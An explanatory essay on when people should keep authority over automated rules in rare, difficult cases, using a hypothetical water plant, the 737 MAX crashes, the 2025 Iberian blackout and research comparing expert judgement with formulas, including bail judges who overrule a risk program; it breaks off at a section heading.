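# When people should keep authority over automated rules in rare, difficult cases

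## What does it mean for a person to have authority over an automated rule?

Software now makes or proposes decisions in cockpits, control rooms, hospitals, courts and benefit offices. Some of it follows conditions that people wrote in advance, and some follows patterns in past data. Usually a trained person, commonly called the operator, runs or supervises the process the software acts on. The operator may be a pilot, a control-room worker, a clinician or a caseworker. Engineers have long disagreed about how much power the operator should keep. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, describes the predominant view in engineering as automating as much as possible and minimizing human involvement. Engineers who do include a person often do so because a regulator requires it, or because something improbable might happen, such as a fault in a nuclear reactor.

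Whether rare, difficult cases are a good reason to keep a person in authority depends on what that person can do when one occurs. Decision authority is the recognised power to decide what happens in a case, together with the means to carry out that decision. One way to use it is to override the software, replacing its decision or recommendation with another.

### How software reaches a decision

In a hypothetical water-treatment plant, each line has a sensor that measures turbidity, the cloudiness of the water. A rule in the plant's software stops a line if its sensor reading stays above a limit for five minutes. The limit is high enough that water above it looks cloudy.

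This is a rule-based system, software that follows rules of the form "if this, then that". Davis and King's *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI* divides such a system into a set of rules, a database of facts and an interpreter that compares the two. In the simplest design, the interpreter checks the rules in a fixed order until it finds one whose conditions match the facts. It carries out that rule's action, which changes the facts, then repeats the process. At the plant, the facts are the sensor readings and a timer, and the action closes a valve.

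The order matters because two rules can match at once. Suppose the plant also has a rule that keeps every line running while the reservoir is low. A storm after a dry month could satisfy both conditions, and the two actions conflict. Programmers call choosing between them conflict resolution. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo list several methods: prefer the rule with the more specific conditions, prefer the one that rests on the most recent facts, or give each rule a set priority (the notes quote a manual that discourages the last). If the stop rule has priority at the plant, somebody decided beforehand that cloudy water is worse than a low reservoir.

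A rule-based system can also record doubt about its facts, though many do not. Davis and King describe MYCIN, an early medical program that gave each fact a number from −1 to 1 for how strongly the evidence confirmed or disconfirmed it. The turbidity rule has no such number, so a reading from a dirty sensor enters the database just like one from a clean sensor.

In a learned model, by contrast, nobody writes the conditions. Engineers take past cases, say ten years of readings paired with laboratory results, and adjust the numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to those results. For a new set of readings, the model might return a probability of 0.8 that the water is unsafe. Someone still has to choose the probability at which the line stops, so a learned model in use often has a small rule at the end of it. The main difference for the operator is that she can dispute a written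 condition ("yes, the reading is high, but the sensor is dirty"), whereas a model's output may depend on thousands of numbers together, with no single condition to dispute. European law makes roughly the same distinction. According to Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's commentary, the EU's AI Act is not meant to cover systems that only execute rules defined by people, so the turbidity rule would probably fall outside it.

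*Semi-Structured Decision Processes* (Kaliardos and Hansman, 1999) sorts decisions by whether the designer has fully prescribed them. Formal procedures and traditional algorithms count as structured. Intuition, judgement and neural networks count as unstructured, because the designer gives up control and leaves the decision to the moment of operation. On this scheme, a fixed rule is a decision that a person has already made, perhaps years earlier, based on what designers understood then. An operator who overrides the turbidity rule is therefore replacing the designer's earlier judgement with her own.

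### Rare, difficult and exceptional

A case can be rare or difficult without being both. Holding an aircraft on its heading and altitude is common and easy, and autopilots do it better than pilots. A total power cut at a water plant may happen once in ten years, but the response is easy because the procedure tells staff to start the generator. Judging from contradictory medical letters whether a claimant can work is difficult, but a caseworker may have to do it several times a week.

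The landing of US Airways flight 1549 on the Hudson River in 2009 was both rare and difficult. After both engines failed, Cummings recounts, the captain had to choose between the river and a nearby airport, and he did so by quickly running through the outcomes in his head. She also points out that the aircraft's software contributed a lot by trimming the plane, computing the best glide speed and adjusting the pitch for landing, all of which pilots find hard to keep up by hand. Even in this case, parts of the work were ordinary enough for designers to have planned for them.

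The cases that matter for authority are exceptional ones, which are not quite the same as rare or difficult ones. A case is exceptional when something that matters to the right decision is missing from the rules or scarce in the training data. Because this depends on the software, a case can be exceptional for a rule but simple for a person. Cummings calls optimisation algorithms "notoriously brittle" because they take account only of the quantifiable variables that designers identified as critical. A case can also be exceptional for the software and too difficult for the person. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the pilots received false information and could not cope with the uncertainty, and the aircraft crashed.

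At the water plant, the exceptional case comes after a storm. Silt has fouled the sensor on one line, so the reading stays above the limit, and the five minutes have begun. The operator, standing beside the line, can see that the water is clear. She has private information, meaning facts about the case that the software does not have. On another day she might instead have tacit knowledge, which is what a skilled person can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words, such as noticing that a pump sounds wrong.

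The figures in this example are invented. Each time a reading crosses the limit, the line either stops or keeps running, and this counts as one decision. Of these decisions, 0.5% are exceptional. The rule is right in 97% of ordinary cases and 40% of exceptional ones, while the operator is right in 92% of ordinary cases and 75% of exceptional ones.

| | Ordinary cases | Exceptional cases | All cases |
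|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 19,900 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Errors if the rule decides | 597 | 60 | 657 |
| Errors if the operator decides | 1,592 | 25 | 1,617 |

Handing every decision to the operator would more than double the errors, even though she is much better at judging exceptional cases. If she decided only those 100 cases and the rule decided the rest, the total would fall from 657 to 622. She would achieve that full saving of 35 errors in 20,000 decisions only if she could tell exactly which cases were exceptional. Counting errors also gives a needless stop and a missed one equal weight, which no water company would do. Her 75% accuracy on the exceptional cases could also fall through deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice once software does the work.

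### A ladder of authority

Several arrangements lie between a person deciding everything and software deciding everything, and five are enough for most purposes. The table describes these five for the plant and lists the corresponding steps of an older ten-level scale.

| Who settles the decision | At the water plant | Level on the ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| The software advises | A message recommends a stop; the operator stops the line or leaves it running | 2 to 4 |
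| The software acts only with approval | The line stops once the operator confirms | 5 |
| The software acts unless the operator vetoes | The line stops after a countdown unless she cancels it | 6 |
| The software acts and the operator can reverse it | The line stops at once; she can restart it | 7 to 9 |
| The software acts and the operator cannot stop it | The line stops and stays locked | 10 |

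Approval and veto both give the operator a say before the system acts, but they differ in what happens if she doesn't respond. If she is away from her desk, a system that needs her approval to stop the line leaves it running, possibly with bad water in it, while a system that lets her veto a stop shuts the line down, possibly for no reason. The designer's choice between them determines which of these mistakes can happen when the operator is inattentive.

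Whether a person can reverse an automated action depends on the process as well as the software. An operator can restart a stopped line within minutes but cannot take back a chemical dose that has already reached the town. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, gives a comparable five-step scheme for weapons, from a person who deliberates over each target to a program that selects a target and attacks without human involvement. The scheme has no step for reversal, which is hardly possible after an attack.

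The ten-level scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 upwards the computer acts by itself. It always informs the person at level 7, informs them on request at level 8, informs them only if it decides to at level 9, and ignores them at level 10. This is the usual modern wording, which differs a little from the original. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the original's lowest levels had a person do everything up to the point where the computer carries out the decision.

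The upper levels of the scale describe what the operator is told about, while the ladder above describes what she can undo. The two are connected because she cannot reverse an action she does not know about.

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated four kinds of work that software can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different degree. At the plant, the sensor gathers readings and the timer and limit analyse them without human involvement, and people can intervene only in the choice of action and the operation of the valve. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with critics of such scales that the underlying models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, but the scales are still widely used to describe who may do what.

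What a system can do is different from what it is allowed to do. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only advise an engineer. Six are also allowed to collect evidence themselves but not to change anything, and two are allowed to make changes within tight limits. Neither of those two has yet been through a controlled comparison of outcomes in live service, so even this limited authority was granted before that kind of evidence existed.

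### When the right to override is empty

A place on the ladder describes only the operator's formal power. To use that power, the operator needs information, time and working controls, and the water plant can lose any of these even if its manual stays the same.

She loses information first if the company moves her to a control room forty kilometres away, where the only sign of the water's condition is the reading from the fouled sensor. She still has the authority to overrule the rule and choose what to do, but she now depends entirely on the failed equipment for information. She knows only what is in the rule's database, so any override would be a guess.

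A veto becomes a formality when checking takes longer than the countdown. If the walk to the line takes eight minutes and the countdown lasts five, the line will stop before she has looked. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), rejects short veto periods for weapons on similar grounds, though the stakes there are higher and the time is shorter. According to the guidelines, people under such pressure suppress doubt and consider only the evidence in front of them, which reinforces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. The guidelines cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war.

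A control can fail less obviously when it changes the action but leaves a false fact in the database. Suppose the operator does reach the line, sees clear water and presses restart. The sensor is still dirty, so the reading is still high, and the rule stops the line again five minutes later. To prevent this, she needs a control that marks the reading as invalid or suspends the rule for that line. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, quoted on openparliament.ca, raised a similar doubt about the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, asking whether the crews' control was sufficient even if they could press a button to override the automated system.

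Organisations can also make the right to override ineffective without changing the equipment. Between 2014 and 2019 Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories, and its advisers had formal authority to change the result. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from above meant that they often could not intervene effectively. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls the extreme form of this quasi-automation, in which a person rubber-stamps an otherwise automatic decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor's report, the source of the Polish example, sets a demanding standard under which oversight is meaningful only if the person's involvement improves the decisions (EDPS, 2025). On the invented figures, an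 operator who overrode the turbidity rule at random would fail that standard, however free she was to do it.

Where these conditions are missing, the plant can still use escalation or a fallback state. Escalation means passing a case from the software to a person, and either of them can start it. For example, a message that the reading jumped within a minute of the storm would prompt the operator to check the line while she still had time. A fallback state is the condition a system enters when neither the software nor a person can be relied on to decide well. The plant could close the line and supply the town from stored water, which is safe until the reservoir runs out.

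## Why do fixed rules go wrong in unusual cases?

The turbidity rule stopped a line of clear water after the storm because silt had fouled the sensor. Fixed rules can fail in other ways besides acting on a false reading. Whoever repairs a rule needs to know which kind of failure occurred, because a change that fixes one kind often does nothing for another.

### Four kinds of failure at the water plant

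A rule can cover too much or too little. After a pipe repair, trapped air comes out of the water as tiny bubbles and turns it milky. The water is safe to drink, but bubbles scatter light much as dirt does, so the reading passes the limit and the line stops. The same rule can also miss dirty water. If the reading stays above the limit for four minutes, drops for a few seconds and rises again, the timer restarts from zero. If this keeps happening, the line can deliver dirty water all afternoon. Language models make similar errors when they apply a written policy too literally.

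Sometimes a rule's inputs leave out a fact that matters. Suppose a lorry spills a colourless solvent into the river upstream of the plant. The water stays clear, so the turbidity sensor gives a correct low reading and the line keeps running. Changing the limit or the timer wouldn't help, because the solvent doesn't make the water cloudy. The plant needs another measurement, or a phone call from someone who saw the lorry.

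The rule uses the right input, but the fouled sensor reports a false value for it. A sensor stuck low is more dangerous than one stuck high, because the line keeps running and nothing alerts the operator.

Rules that are each sound can also combine badly. Suppose the plant has four lines, each with its own sensor and its own copy of the rule, and sediment has settled in the pipes. When one line stops, the other three carry a third more water. The faster flow stirs up sediment and raises their readings, so a second line stops. The remaining two then carry double their usual load, and a few minutes later the town has no water. Each rule worked as intended on its own line, so an engineer who tested the lines one at a time would have found no fault.

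### Why every general rule misfires somewhere

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book V, chapter 10), Aristotle argued that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is always correct. Lawmakers therefore write for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle blamed these errors on the variety of human affairs, not on the law or the lawmaker. His remedy was equity, which means correcting the law in a particular case by deciding as the lawmaker would have if present. On this view, an operator who restarts the line after seeing clear water is completing the designer's work.

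The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart traced part of the problem to language. In a 1958 article he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where somebody has to decide whether the rule applies. Lon Fuller replied the same year with a case in which some citizens want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but few people would think that banning it serves the rule's purpose.

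Programming a rule removes most of the uncertainty Hart described about whether a rule covers a borderline case. The turbidity rule has almost no borderline cases, since a reading is either above the limit or not. Fuller's problem remains, because a rule can clearly apply to a case and still defeat its own purpose there.

Frederick Schauer gave a general account of such cases in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Each rule has a purpose, but it picks out cases by a feature that only usually goes with that purpose. A restaurant bans dogs because dogs tend to disturb the customers. The ban covers too much, because it keeps out a quiet guide dog, and too little, because it lets in a man shouting into his phone. Schauer also pointed out that if the staff depart from the ban whenever it serves its purpose badly, they are judging for themselves who is disturbing, and the ban has no effect on their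 decisions. Likewise, the turbidity rule becomes only advice if the operator may restart a line whenever she thinks the water is fine.

In a 1980 paper on circumscription, a method of formal reasoning, John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, considered how a program could represent the fact that a rowing boat can cross a river. The boat must have oars, the oars must be unbroken, they must fit the rowlocks, and so on. Nobody can list every condition on which an action's success depends, a difficulty known as the qualification problem. People get by because they assume that nothing is wrong until they have a reason to think otherwise. The turbidity rule makes the same assumption about the sensor, its cable and the flow of water past it, but it cannot take reasons for doubt into account.

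These arguments show that a general rule will be wrong in some cases. They don't settle how often that happens or whether the person who steps in does any better, which are questions of fact.

### The brittleness of expert systems

Programmers ran into the qualification problem with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which encoded specialists' knowledge as hundreds or thousands of rules. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), McCarthy described how MYCIN, a medical program for bacterial infections, recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died of cholera long before that. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well.

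Researchers called this weakness brittleness. A brittle program performs well inside its field but fails abruptly outside it, often with no sign to the user that the case is outside its field. In 1999, Kaliardos and Hansman judged that expert systems had fallen short of the early claim that they would surpass human abilities, and that in most practical settings they were mainly useful for supporting human decisions.

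Rule-based systems were still useful in narrow fields. Digital Equipment Corporation used a system called XCON for years to work out which parts a customer's computer order needed. The company controlled the list of parts, so there were fewer surprises than in medicine. But XCON still grew to thousands of rules, and its engineers had to keep rewriting them as the products changed.

### A false input: the Boeing 737 MAX

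Two crashes of the 737 MAX show the harm a single false input can cause. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed this reliance on one sensor among nine contributing factors in the first crash.

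On 29 October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a reading that was far too high, and the plane's MCAS software pushed the nose down. Each time the pilots trimmed it back up, the software paused, then pushed it down again because the false reading was still there. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board (DW, *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash*, 2019). Five months later, a similar malfunction brought down another Boeing 737 MAX in Ethiopia, killing 157 (HeraldNet, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*).

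The investigators of the second crash largely agreed about the software, though they disagreed about much else. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces the Ethiopian authorities' statement of the probable cause, which was repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS due to erroneous sensor data. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, traced the erroneous data to an impact that broke off the sensor's vane, most likely a bird strike, and complained that the final report left out its evidence. France's BEA (2023) agreed with the Ethiopian conclusions on MCAS and objected mainly to the analysis of the crew's performance.

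It is disputed whether the crews could have saved the aircraft. In comments quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB argued that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered by following the procedures that existed at the time. Some evidence supports this. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew met the same fault, cut power to the motor that moves the tail surface, and landed safely. However, Aviation Week describes MCAS as largely unknown before the first crash, and afterwards regulators required written instructions for pilots but no formal training. The crews had a way to override the automation, but they had to work out within minutes, with alarms sounding, which system was acting on bad data.

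### Rules that combined badly: the Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report on 20 March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel blamed a combination of many factors, including a cascade of automatic protective disconnections, rather than a single root cause.

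Relays protect power plants from high voltage by disconnecting ("tripping") them when the voltage passes a set threshold. This is sensible for a single plant, but *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains how it raised the voltage for the others in Spain. Alternating-current networks carry reactive power, energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that tripped stopped absorbing it. The lines that had carried its output also became more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage further. The higher voltage could then trip the next plant.

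In the half hour before the cascade, the grid began to oscillate. Control-room staff calmed it by reconnecting lines and cutting exports, which also raised the voltage. At 12:32:57, protection equipment tripped a transformer near Granada, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) then records the loss of 727 megawatts in Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts across five provinces a second later. By 12:33:24 the peninsula had lost its last link with the rest of Europe.

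Some of the individual relays were also set wrong. Bialek notes that Spanish transmission voltages stayed below 435 kilovolts until 12:33:18, and protection should not disconnect a plant below that level. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel found thresholds below the required limits at some plants, and some relays that tripped at once, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The trade publication Digital Substation counts at least ten trips that broke the applicable requirements. These rules disconnected plants in situations they should not have covered, and the way they combined spread the damage. The panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips in the third group, so nobody can say exactly how much of the cascade came from bad settings.

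A second automatic defence, load shedding, did not use voltage as an input. When the grid's frequency falls, which normally means that generation is short, load shedding disconnects customers to bring demand back in line with supply. It worked as designed in both countries. But the underlying problem was voltage, and disconnecting customers removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Bialek adds that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

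Even the rule for classifying grid incidents had a gap, because it counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces a section of the panel's report, which says the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds. The event that led to the blackout therefore did not register as an overvoltage violation in Spain. This made little difference, since the incident reached the highest class on another criterion.

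The blackout is not a case for putting people in control of the relays, because only 27 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the final separation. The panel criticised the manual switching of shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 Spanish staff had about 58% of the reactors' capacity connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. The panel recommended automatic control of these reactors, among other changes. It also identified voltage control as the central failure. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes its finding that voltage control in the Spanish system was not effective. With better control, the relays might never have needed to act.

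### Can designers add more rules?

Adding the missing rules often fixes these problems. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off when they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. This would have prevented the false activations on both flights.

The possible cases multiply faster than designers can examine them. Suppose the water plant's engineers list thirty yes/no conditions, such as whether it is raining, whether the reservoir is low and whether anyone has cleaned the sensor this week. These give 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion. Checking one per second, day and night, would take 34 years.

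That figure overstates the problem somewhat. Most conditions don't affect one another, and a single rule ("if the sensor is disconnected, ignore it") settles half of the combinations. Engineers can also test the conditions in pairs. Thirty conditions form 435 pairs with four settings each, so this takes 1,740 tests, which is manageable on a simulator. But pairwise tests miss failures that need several conditions together. Power Magazine reports that none of the factors the panel identified in Spain would have caused the collapse alone.

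Counting combinations also works only if the engineers already have the right thirty conditions. A rule needs inputs that somebody has defined beforehand, as Kaliardos and Hansman point out, and the solvent spill is not one of the thirty. Rezabek (2017), in *Why automation has limitations in emergency situations*, makes the practical version of this point about industrial plants, where engineers would have to write the logic for thousands of alarms and allow for false alarms, frozen measurements and readings that contradict each other.

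Exceptions to a rule need exceptions of their own. The engineers might tell the software to ignore a reading that jumps during a storm, because silt has probably fouled the sensor. But storms also wash real mud into the river, so the jump may be real. The engineers could then require a second sensor to confirm the reading, but silt can foul both. Comparing sensors can fail in aircraft for the same reason. Ice blocked more than one speed sensor on Air France flight 447.

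An exception can also do more harm than good when the cases it is meant for are rare. In the invented figures for the plant, 60 of the rule's 657 errors fall in exceptional cases. Suppose a new exception corrects 30 of those 60 but misfires in 40 of the 19,303 ordinary cases that the rule used to get right. The misfire rate is about 0.2%, which would look excellent in a test, but the total number of errors rises from 657 to 667.

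### What rules do well

Because extra exceptions have this drawback, a crude rule is sometimes better than a refined one, or than letting a person make the exceptions. Other people can plan around a fixed rule. If the town's hospital knows exactly when a line will stop, it can size its storage tank accordingly. Kaliardos and Hansman add that written rules let many people pool what they know and allow novices to decide well without understanding the reasoning behind each step. Rules are also easier to audit. Investigators could identify relay settings in Spain as wrong because they had written requirements to compare them with, whereas an inspector has nothing to check when a plant manager acts on an unrecorded hunch.

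A rule treats people unequally when it gives the same answer to people whose situations differ in ways that matter. Equal treatment is still a common argument for rules, especially in public offices, where two claimants with the same facts should get the same answer, but Schauer was sceptical of it. A faulty rule also repeats its error for everyone it applies to, as Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, Robodebt, did on a large scale.

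Schauer put more weight on rules as a way of distributing power. A rule takes a decision away from the person on the spot, which is worthwhile when that person is likely to decide badly because of prejudice, haste or pressure. An operator whose manager hates stoppages may find reasons to judge the water clear. People acting in good faith can also decide badly. Rezabek, who defends operators' judgement, mentions the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island as a disaster the operator could have averted by letting the interlocks, the plant's automatic protective actions, function.

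In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of the two. With a rule, such as a speed limit, somebody works out the right answer before any cases arise. With a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a court works it out afterwards, case by case. Kaplow argued that rules need not be cruder than standards, since a lawmaker can write a very detailed rule. The main difference is how often somebody has to work out the answer. Advance study is worth the cost when similar cases come up thousands of times, as with the turbidity limit. For a solvent spill that may happen once in thirty years, it is usually cheaper to decide when it happens.

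Kaplow's argument needs adjusting for emergencies, because a standard is useful only if someone has time to apply it. A pilot with a fire warning has seconds to act, so airlines write procedures for such events even though most crews never face one. The solvent may take hours to reach the intake, so the operator has time to call the laboratory and think.

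## Do experienced people beat a formula when the case is unusual?

If a caller saw a lorry spill solvent into the river, the water plant's operator has an excellent reason to overrule the turbidity rule. Most reasons for overruling a rule are weaker, and researchers can test whether acting on them improves decisions. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple formulas since the 1920s. More recently, economists have studied professionals who are free to reject a program's recommendation. Nearly all of this research covers everyday decisions, so it is only indirect evidence about exceptional cases.

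### Meehl's broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for letting experts make exceptions in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the prediction.

The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare. A researcher who fitted it to several hundred professors may not have included any with a broken leg, so the data could not show what difference the injury makes. The doctor doesn't need such data because she knows that a broken leg makes it hard to get around, and therefore hard to go to the cinema.

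The broken-leg example is persuasive because nobody disputes the injury and its effect is close to certain. Many facts that experts cite are less certain, and so are their effects. A college counsellor who feels that a student lacks drive may be wrong, and even if she is right, drive may affect his grades less than she thinks.

Meehl worried that experts would treat too many facts as "broken legs", or reasons to overrule the formula. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that clinicians who can freely overrule a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. They thought that clinicians who overruled the formula more sparingly might beat it, but said that nobody had studied this properly.

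In the invented water plant example, false exceptions quickly use up the gain. Suppose the operator recognises 80 of the 100 exceptional cases and decides those herself. The rule would have made 48 errors in those cases and she makes 20, so she avoids 28. But each time she mistakes an ordinary case for an exceptional one, she replaces a rule that errs 3% of the time with her own judgement, which errs 8% of the time. On average, 560 such cases add 28 errors and cancel the gain. There are 19,900 ordinary cases, so to make fewer errors overall than the rule alone, she has to leave the rule in charge of more than 97% of them.

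### Eighty years of comparisons

Most of Meehl's book deals with ordinary predictions. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a web page of extracts from the book, reproduces his count of 16 to 20 studies, depending on which ones qualify. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinician or more accurate. Nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, a return to crime or recovery from severe mental illness.

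A study by a researcher named Melton compared fourteen counsellors with a formula in predicting the first-year grades of 543 students. The formula used only a test score and high school rank. The counsellors had both, along with further test results and an interview of up to an hour with each student. Eleven counsellors were less accurate than the formula, and the other three beat it by margins that could be due to chance. Counsellors who saw the formula's prediction before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula, though this result was only borderline significant.

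Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

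Much of this advantage seems to come from how formulas combine facts. Meehl described a study in which skilled readers of case files rated several features of each case from a first interview. A crude formula combining their ratings correlated at 0.52 with the outcome in a new sample of 47 cases. The readers' own predictions of the outcome, made from the same interviews, had no validity. This suggests that an expert can sometimes contribute more by supplying a fact than by making the decision. At the plant, that would mean marking the sensor reading as invalid and letting the rule work with the remaining information.

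These results don't contradict the broken-leg argument, because broken-leg cases are rare and an expert could be far better at them without changing the overall average much. For example, the formula would still do better overall in a study of the invented water plant. Meehl also complained that only five of his studies reported results for each clinician separately, which made it hard to tell whether some clinicians consistently beat the formula.

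### Bail judges who overrule a program

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) have since addressed that complaint in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail in a large city on the US east coast, where judges decide whether defendants go free before trial. By law, the judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. A simple program adds up points for facts such as age and prior arrests, scores each defendant from 1 to 6 and recommends release or detention. The judge also sees a report with information the program doesn't use, including details of the charge and notes from a pretrial officer.

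The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges can overrule the program for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

A judge may overrule the program just because she is more lenient, which doesn't make her a better or worse predictor. The study therefore compared each judge with the program at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the study compared them with the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. The group with less misconduct reflects the better predictions.

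But nobody can observe misconduct for everyone the program would have released, because judges detained some of those defendants, and a person in jail cannot miss a court date. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because people's decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. The share of judges who do worse than the program is 0% if all of these detained defendants would have committed misconduct and 98% if none of them would have.

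Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota to estimate the misconduct rate if every defendant were released. Judges work in shifts around the clock, so which judge a defendant gets is largely a matter of chance, and each judge sees a similar mix of people. Some judges release almost everyone, and the misconduct rate among the people they release is close to the rate for all defendants. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, fitted a line and read off an estimate of 14.7% at 100% release. They then repeated the exercise for defendants below each risk score. The estimate was 13.8% if the program released only the people it recommends for release, just over 80% of the total.

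On this measure, about 90% of the judges do worse than the program when they overrule it, and about 10% do better. With release rates unchanged, the judges' overrides raise misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges do worse than they would by choosing at random whom to release. That figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, and the data are too noisy to grade individual judges. The results held up with other methods of extrapolation and when only violent crime was counted.

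Meehl wondered whether a "good" clinician is reliably good or just the luckiest of several mediocre guessers. Angelova and colleagues tested this question on judges by splitting each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. After they allowed for statistical noise, judges' performance in the two halves correlated at 0.64, so some judges seem to have lasting skill.

The study compared two groups of judges to find out what the better ones do differently. The better group includes every judge except those who are worse than the program with at least 90% probability, so it is wider than the top 10%. The two groups overrode the program about equally often and made similar use of the facts available to it, but they differed in how they used information the program lacks. The weaker judges were harsher on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact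 predicts misconduct well. They were also more willing to release defendants whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct.

The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After hearing the case of someone who had just been charged with a homicide or another serious violent crime while free before trial, they released other defendants less often. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker ones put far more weight on demographic factors such as race.

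Judges who overrule a program in 18% of cases cannot be responding only to rare, decisive facts that the program misses. The 90% figure mostly reflects disagreements about fairly ordinary defendants, and it doesn't measure how well the judges did with the few unusual ones.

### Sales forecasts and stock

Sales forecasting comes closer to the broken-leg example, because planners often know about a specific event. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where a program forecast demand for each product and planners could then change the forecast. Their changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help, but small ones often made the forecast worse. Planners also did better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it, which suggests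 they tended to be too optimistic.

A planner who halves a forecast has probably heard something specific, such as that a big customer has cancelled, while one who changes it by 3% may just be reacting to last month's figures. If so, the size of a change roughly indicates whether the planner has important information that the formula leaves out, and a company could forbid small changes without losing much.

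Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found a similar split in a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could overrule a program's stocking decisions. Their overrides reduced profit by almost 6% overall, but raised it on products whose sales were still growing and lowered it on mature and declining ones. Growing products have a short sales history, so the program has less data and the merchant's own knowledge is more useful.

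Forecasters and merchants soon see how their products sell. Bail judges get much less feedback, because when police rearrest a released defendant, the new case generally goes to a different judge. This may partly explain why planners' adjustments helped more often than judges' overrides, although none of these studies tested it.

### Radiologists and the patient's history

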